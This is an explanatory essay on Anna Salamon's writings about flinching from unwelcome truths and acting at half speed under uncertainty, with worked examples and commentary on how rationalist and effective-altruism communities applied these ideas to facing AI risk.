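Other readers said that slowing down gives the driver time to think. How much time to spend thinking depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. A driver who knew where the hotel was would always arrive in 10 minutes, while the best plan without that knowledge takes 15 on average. Knowing therefore saves 5 minutes on average, so pulling over to read a map makes sense if it takes less time than that. Driving the whole first leg at 30 adds 10 minutes, which is more than even perfect knowledge would save.

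Slowing down briefly is easier to defend. Suppose five minutes of thought would settle the question. A driver who stops to think gains nothing, arriving after 15 minutes on average. Thinking while driving ahead at 30 cuts the average to 13.75 minutes, and driving at 60 cuts it to 12.5 if the driver can think just as well at that speed. So it is better to keep moving in the likelier direction, and slowing down makes sense if driving fast interferes with thinking. Salamon accepts that a short stop might have been sensible if it made thinking easier. But she had no GPS and could not have worked out where the hotel was by thinking longer, so she had to drive somewhere to find out.

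Half speed can even be exactly right when the driver knows when evidence will arrive, a case one reader raised. Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be 10 miles ahead or 4 miles behind, and a friend will phone with the answer in six minutes. At 60 mph, the driver will be 4 miles from one site and 10 from the other when the call comes. At 30 mph, they will be 7 miles from both. The average distance left is 7 miles either way, but the slower driver avoids the risk of having 10 miles to go.

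### Mistakes that can't be undone

Some readers defended slowing down as a way to limit the damage if one is wrong. On Salamon's road, a wrong choice wastes a few minutes and the driver can reverse it. But one reader described a driver on a frozen lake who suspects the ice is thin. A mistake there could be fatal, and speed is part of the danger, so great care makes sense.

A parkour jump is also hard to undo, but the danger there comes from hesitating too late. A beginner should consider any doubts before the last safe stopping point and jump with full force once past it. If a mistake would be irreversible, that is a good reason to spend longer deciding, but it is a reason to act more gently afterwards only if gentleness reduces the harm.

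### Hedging and half-heartedness

A reader argued that hesitation is often valuable and that Salamon should say which kinds are valid. Salamon agreed that people should think through scenarios and make safeguards in case their picture is wrong. But she opposed spending time with a friend while most of one's mind is stuck on an unfinished paper. People who hedge picture both possibilities and look for an action that turns out acceptably in each. She wrote that this often means running tests at full speed, one after another.

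Salamon also mentioned an experiment in which the right policy is to bet on blue every time while trying to work out a better theory. A person can follow this policy without believing that blue is certain. If blue comes up at random 70% of the time, always betting on it wins 70% of bets, while dividing bets 70 to 30 to match the odds wins only 58%.

Lizka Vaintrob described further exceptions in April 2023, in a post recommending Salamon's essay to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The clearest exception is when speed itself causes the problem. Fast growth may strain an organization's managers and damage its team culture, so someone worried about this has good reason to slow down. Vaintrob also says that being careful, hedging and keeping options open can look like half-speed without being the same mistake.

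Her other main exception is for people who need room to investigate. Someone who doubts they are in the right job may be unable to drop their responsibilities for a month, but could reduce their hours and use the time to try other work. Vaintrob contrasts this with staying in the job and putting less energy into it. The two people might get equally little done for their employer, but the first will learn something about what to do next. In the hotel example, she would accept half speed if driving fast takes mental energy, pulling over is difficult, and the driver can make progress by thinking or using a GPS.

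She is less definite about rest. Tired people who feel they ought to work may do work-related things that are slightly relaxing, and so neither get much done nor recover. Vaintrob thinks they should probably either work or rest, but says the compromise may help people who can't otherwise let themselves take a break.

A chemical engineer replied to Salamon by quoting a corporate motto that 10% of decisions need to be right and 90% just need to be taken. The engineer reasoned that someone who can't decide between two projects probably expects similar results from them, so the choice hardly matters, except in decisions about safety. The hotel example shows a gap in this reasoning. If the hotel is equally likely to be ahead or behind, both directions take 20 minutes on average, but knowing the right one would save 10 minutes, twice as much as when one direction was 75% likely. People torn between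 two options may be looking at equally good ones, or one may be much better and they don't know which, in which case finding out can help a lot.

### Confidence without certainty

Two days after Salamon's essay, Nate Soares, then director of MIRI, published "Confidence all the way up". In it, he also says that the correct response to uncertainty is not to proceed at half speed. People told Soares that he seemed very sure of himself, which puzzled him because he was usually the first in a conversation to give probabilities and error bars.

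He explains that he meets each doubt with confidence one level higher. When he is unsure of a claim, he trusts his analysis. When he doubts the analysis, he trusts his ways of reasoning, and when he doubts those, he relies on friends and safeguards to make him notice his errors. If those fail too, he expects to fail at his goals, and he has accepted this.

Salamon's driver has two clear options and needs to choose between them. Soares is more concerned with people who can't begin, such as someone who can't suggest how a society could break up monopolies because they expect every answer to be wrong. He would rather produce several bad answers, understand why they are bad, and use them as well as he can. He estimates that eight of the ten most competent people he has met think roughly this way. This is weak evidence that the habit makes people competent, since he doesn't say how common it is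 among everyone else. His method also works only if the safeguards are real, because a person whose friends never contradict them could feel just as confident and learn nothing from their mistakes.

### Why this matters for flinching

A start-up founder who thinks that full effort requires certainty has a reason not to look for flaws in the company, since finding even a minor one could make them work less hard. In the flinching essay's terms, they have put "will this succeed?" and "should I work hard on it today?" in one bucket.

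Another invented example separates the two questions. Suppose a company's success would be worth 100 points to its founder, and full effort uses up 5 points. Full effort gives a 10% chance of success, so it is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points on average. Half effort uses up only 2.5 points but cuts the chance to 2%, for an average loss of half a point. The founder should therefore work at full effort, even while believing the company will probably fail. If they then discover a flaw that lowers the chance to 4% even with full effort, they should stop rather than drop to half effort, because even full effort would now lose a point on average.

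The founder therefore doesn't need to protect their belief to protect their work. They can promise themselves to work at full force until a set date and then look honestly for flaws, or to look sooner if they glimpse something that might be fatal. This is also a way to follow the step in Salamon's procedure for flinches where she promises to make each decision separately. The promise doesn't remove every motive for looking away. Like Carol, the founder in the flinching essay, they may find a flaw that means giving up the company, and they may not want to know. They also have to keep working hard while in doubt, which is difficult.

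## How have the essays been used in facing AI risk?

Two examples in the flinching essay are about catastrophe. Eleanore believes there is no important existential risk, and she is reluctant to consider whether she is wrong because the subject might take over her life. Salamon also asks what would be bad about knowing something, and gives the typical answer that short AI timelines would mean rethinking all one's plans.

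CFAR's handbook adds the example of Bryce, a student interested in effective altruism who is trying to balance personal satisfaction against doing good after graduation. Bryce's friend Courtney keeps bringing up existential risk, and Bryce keeps shutting her down by calling it a "Pascal's mugging". In the thought experiment behind the term, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to show that you should pay. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed and refuse.

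That is a sensible response to a risk of one in a trillion, but not to one in ten. By using the label, Bryce assumes an answer to the question Courtney wants to discuss, which is how likely a catastrophe is. The handbook also describes question substitution, in which people swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. Bryce may be answering "do I want this to decide my career?" instead.

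### Three questions for Eleanore

Eleanore has at least three questions in her bucket: how likely a catastrophe is, what she should do about it, and what she may keep. Following Salamon's procedure, she would promise to decide the second and third separately, and then look into the first. If she concluded that the risk is 10%, she would not yet have agreed to do anything about it.

The second question is the hardest to separate from the first. Suppose Eleanore could lower the risk of human extinction by one in a hundred million by changing careers. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 lives on average, so she would have reason to consider it. She can't honestly promise that the risk won't affect her plans, but she can promise to consider whether she would be good at the new work, whether it would help, and what she owes other people. Salamon similarly says of short timelines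 that she can decide not to rethink her plans if that is actually better.

The third question depends on what Eleanore thinks morality demands. Salamon warns in a footnote against adopting the goal of maximizing everyone's well-being while treating oneself and one's loved ones as nothing special. She thinks the parts of a person that want other things will then pursue them by distorting their beliefs. If Eleanore accepted that goal, a high risk really might require her to give up everything she enjoys, so she would have a good reason not to look at the risk.

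### What happened to people who looked

Eleanore's fear turned out to be realistic. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) described talking over twelve years with a few hundred people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI could transform or end the human world. She compared their experience to losing a childhood religion, as CFAR's Q&A had. People agonized over buying a hot cocoa because the money might do more good elsewhere. They went to the beach because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list, and then couldn't enjoy it. Some stopped studying mathematics or history for fun, or wondered whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high. Others thought they should let a random person at MIRI decide their career.

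Salamon's explanation is close to a bucket error. People who have just become atheists may doubt for a while that it is worth getting out of bed or caring about their friends. Most atheists think both are worthwhile, but people who based those beliefs on God have to find other reasons. Similarly, a huge change in how someone pictures the world may undermine their reasons for being honest, even though better reasons exist. Salamon suggests showing newcomers what bucket errors about AI risk look like and letting them talk to people who have been through the same thing.

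Many people told Salamon they avoided the subject of AI risk for fear of becoming unstable. Some felt safe enough to think about it after learning CFAR's techniques, though at least one later said this confidence had been a mistake. These are Salamon's impressions of people she happened to meet, so they don't show how common such trouble is.

She also suspected that CFAR had sometimes weakened people's defences. Participants used to say things like "I know it's not rational, but I also like" some activity. Workshops encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, and some came to see everything they cared about as serving one supreme goal. This raises a problem for her 2016 procedure, in which a person keeps taking a flinch apart until the reluctance is gone. Some reluctance may be a general defence against persuasive nonsense, and a person who removes it to consider one claim may still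 need it against later ones.

Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, replied that he had experienced most of these disruptions, but that Salamon's explanation was incomplete. He traced his own to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. When suicidal friends clung to him for help, he felt, as he did about AI risk, that he had no right to rest while others were so much worse off. Part of his recovery was rejecting an extreme form of consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, but the problems cleared up more thoroughly only after he dealt with the guilt and worthlessness. He also suspected that people with such feelings are especially drawn to a community that offers correct rules for thinking and acting.

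If Sotala is right, separating the questions won't be enough for everyone. Someone who already feels worthless may agree that it's fine to buy hot cocoa despite a 10% risk and still feel unable to buy it. Ben Pace, another commenter, had a milder experience. As a student, he opened meetings with friends by listing ten to fifteen topics and working out which were the most useful to discuss. This put many of them off. He described such problems as transitional and the overall effect on his life as strongly positive.

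### Is AI risk an emergency?

By 2022, people were telling Salamon that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, argued that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep makes sense if a problem has to be solved in five hours, but not if it will take a year. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what is needed, and may reasonably take a mind-numbing job with long hours. People who don't know what will help should mostly protect their general abilities, since these are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

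To see how much the length matters, suppose a steady worker produces 1 unit a year, while someone who sprints produces 1.5 in the first year, then is exhausted and produces 0.5 in each later year.

| Length of the emergency | Steady worker | Sprinter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 5 years | 5 | 3.5 |

If the work has only a 20% chance of helping, the sprinter's extra half unit in the first year is worth 0.1 units on average.

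Salamon said she wouldn't be too surprised if the period of highest risk was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She was more confident that people poorly understood how to make AI safe, and her advice rests mainly on that. Someone who now expects powerful AI very soon can disagree with her about the timing and still accept much of the advice. She wanted people to build lasting resources such as trust in each other's words, scientific and engineering skill, practice at finishing projects in groups, and deep friendships. She still favoured doing the obvious safety experiments, as long as people didn't burn out doing them. She also thought people shouldn't set aside their hopes of love and children because of AI risk, though she found this opinion the hardest to justify.

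One reader realized that they found emergencies, such as fires, attractive because every move is forced. Eleanore flinches from the danger because it seems to settle every other question, and this reader was drawn to emergencies for the same reason. Both reactions may come from the same bucket error.

The advice is compatible with the half-speed essay, which recommends working at full force in spite of doubt, because that essay is about how a person carries out whatever they are doing at the time. Someone can work hard on an experiment until six o'clock and then give their whole attention to dinner with a friend. Salamon gives the example of half-heartedly seeing a friend while worrying about work, which can leave a person with neither work done nor rest.

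People can use "building general abilities" as an excuse for never choosing a direction. Salamon's test for whether someone has responded well to an emergency is whether they are exercising, studying, keeping up a decent home and facing awkward truths. A person could pass it for years without doing anything about AI, so they would also need to set a date for deciding whether to use their new abilities on the problem.

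### Salamon's posts of 2025

In September 2025, CFAR announced its first workshops after about five years of little activity. In a footnote, Salamon wrote that fear and urgency had helped create "tricky dynamics" at CFAR, and pointed readers to her 2022 essay. In CFAR's fundraising post that December, she wrote, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time. I was in an emergency." She had judged which participants were worth her attention largely by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate or spread the community's culture, and had been too tired to notice other talents.

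In 2016, some readers worried that CFAR's focus on AI would put pressure on its students. Salamon's later account largely supports this concern. She wrote that the November 2025 workshop seemed free of these problems, because the instructors felt relaxed and participants found it friendly. A former instructor was unconvinced and advised friends and family not to attend. The former instructor said that more than 95% of participants seemed unaffected by the earlier problems, but that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first. So people should be careful about whom they let help them examine their flinches.

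*Ethical Design Patterns* (Salamon, 2025) returns to flinching without naming the 2016 essays. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in 1840s Vienna that doctors could prevent many deaths among women giving birth by washing their hands. The hospital fired him. Salamon suspects that many people looked away because they would otherwise have had to choose between ignoring the deaths and denouncing their friends as killers. One of the few doctors who accepted Semmelweis's finding later killed himself, apparently out of guilt over patients he had probably infected.

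Salamon sees a similar difficulty with the rule that companies probably shouldn't build something if most experts think it has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. She finds the rule almost obvious, yet has trouble supporting it wholeheartedly. She thinks people hold back for fear that it will override other things they value, such as limits on government power. She proposes working out "bridging" rules for how to apply two principles when they conflict, as Jewish law does when it permits breaking the Sabbath to save a life. This extends the separation step from one person to a whole society, since people could admit that AI is dangerous without first agreeing to give a government unlimited control over it.

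A commenter doubted that such rules would have helped in the past. Governments acted on cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after highly visible damage. The commenter blamed the delay on unclear evidence and the power of concentrated interests. A company that profits from lead has a motive to deny the danger even if it isn't confusing separate questions.

### Is "technology" a bucket?

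In July 2023, a writer on the EA Forum used Salamon's term against people who expect AI to turn out well because technology usually has. The writer argued that ploughs, computer viruses and glucose monitors have too little in common for the label "technology" to predict anything useful about AI, and that people who think all technology is bad make the same mistake. AI could just as well be called a weapon or an alien mind, which would lead to a different forecast, so the writer thought it better to ask how a more intelligent entity might harm people and whether it could.

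One commenter defended the general rule that technological progress is good. They compared it to the rule that lying is bad, which has exceptions but reminds people tempted to lie that they need strong evidence for making one. They also thought many people are too pessimistic about new technology, but they still considered the existential risk from AI far too high and supported careful regulation. The two therefore disagreed more about their starting assumptions than about what to do.

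The defence seems right but incomplete. A general rule is useful when one knows little about a case, but it becomes an error when it stops someone from looking at the details. Another commenter pointed out that the stakes matter too. "Will AI probably be good?" and "is the risk small enough to accept?" belong in separate buckets, because someone can believe that AI has a 90% chance of going wonderfully and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

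### Continuing while in doubt

The half-speed essay has been useful to people who doubt whether their own work does any good. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's 2023 post about the essay wrote that, after a retreat in the winter of 2021–22, they became deeply unsure whether their job building the effective altruism community helped or harmed the world. They kept doing it with less energy, which hurt their work, mental health and relationships with colleagues. Looking back, they thought they should have stopped to investigate, committed to the job for a set period, or left.

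They had serious reasons for doubt. Introductory courses seemed to produce mostly people who wanted to run more introductory courses, and the job was so enjoyable that it was easy to find reasons to do it. They estimated about a one-in-three chance that the effective altruism and AI safety communities would do more harm than good if they continued in roughly the same form.

Suppose a job has a two-thirds chance of doing 100 points of good and a one-third chance of doing 100 points of harm. Full effort is worth 33 points on average, half effort about 17 and quitting 0. Half effort can't be the best choice here, since its value always falls between the other two. Someone who could find out whether the job was good or harmful, and continue only if it was good, would average 67 points. Investigating would therefore be worth up to 33 points, as much as working at full effort without investigating.

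### When speed is the danger

Another commenter on Vaintrob's post worried that careless readers would apply it to AI development itself. They might conclude that companies should build AI at full speed and then reverse at full speed if that proved to be a mistake. Vaintrob edited the opening of her post in response.

The hotel example doesn't support that conclusion. Driving at 60 didn't make Salamon's road more dangerous, and she could always turn round. With AI, moving fast leaves less time to discover how a system might fail, and a bad enough failure could be permanent. Suppose researchers need eight years to learn how to control a powerful system that companies could build in four. At half speed, the companies would finish when the researchers did. The extra years would help only if people used them for safety work, and they would help less if only one company slowed down.

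People who want slower AI development for this reason have chosen a slower pace for its effects and can campaign for it at full effort, so they are not giving a half-speed response. Salamon herself listed more time before advanced AI among the resources she would like.

### Trying less hard

Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, argues that people who work on the long-term future should, other things being equal, try less hard. They often can't tell whether they are doing good or harm. A badly designed law could make AI more dangerous, activists could turn the public against their cause, and earlier AI safety efforts contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People doing this work therefore need unusually good judgement, but trying hard makes them more prone to motivated reasoning and leaves them less room to reflect.

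Schmied cites Salamon's 2022 essay as one of the closest earlier arguments, but offers little evidence that effort distorts judgement, beyond saying that this is well known in psychology. The post also suggests that wanting and believing are hard to tell apart because both are expectations about the world. A LessWrong reader objected that they are very different, since beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't true yet.

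Even if Schmied is right about the distortion, the conclusion depends on how likely the work is to do good. Suppose a moderate worker does 100 points of good or harm and has a 60% chance of noticing harm in time to prevent it. A very hard worker does 150 points but has only a 20% chance of noticing. If the work is twice as likely to be good as bad, the hard worker averages 60 points and the moderate worker 53. If the odds are 51 to 49, the hard worker averages 18 and the moderate worker 31. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the real odds are even closer.

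One commenter replied that reflecting on one's course can itself be a way of trying hard, so Schmied should instead advise people to rush less in a direction they have already fixed. Another suggested that individuals could be biased as long as the group judged well, as a court can reach a fair verdict after hearing two one-sided lawyers. Schmied answered that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future, so bad ideas don't fail as they might in a market. The community builder had also noticed that people with doubts tended to leave and more enthusiastic people replaced them, which deprives the group of the opposing side that a fair verdict requires.

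Schmied's argument also weakens a promise the half-speed essay relies on. Someone who works at full force until a set date and then evaluates the results will be judging a project to which they have just given months. They could write down beforehand what would make them stop, or ask someone with no stake in the project to judge it. Working less hard may not be enough. The community builder had already cut their effort, but spent the saved energy worrying instead of finding out whether the work did any good.
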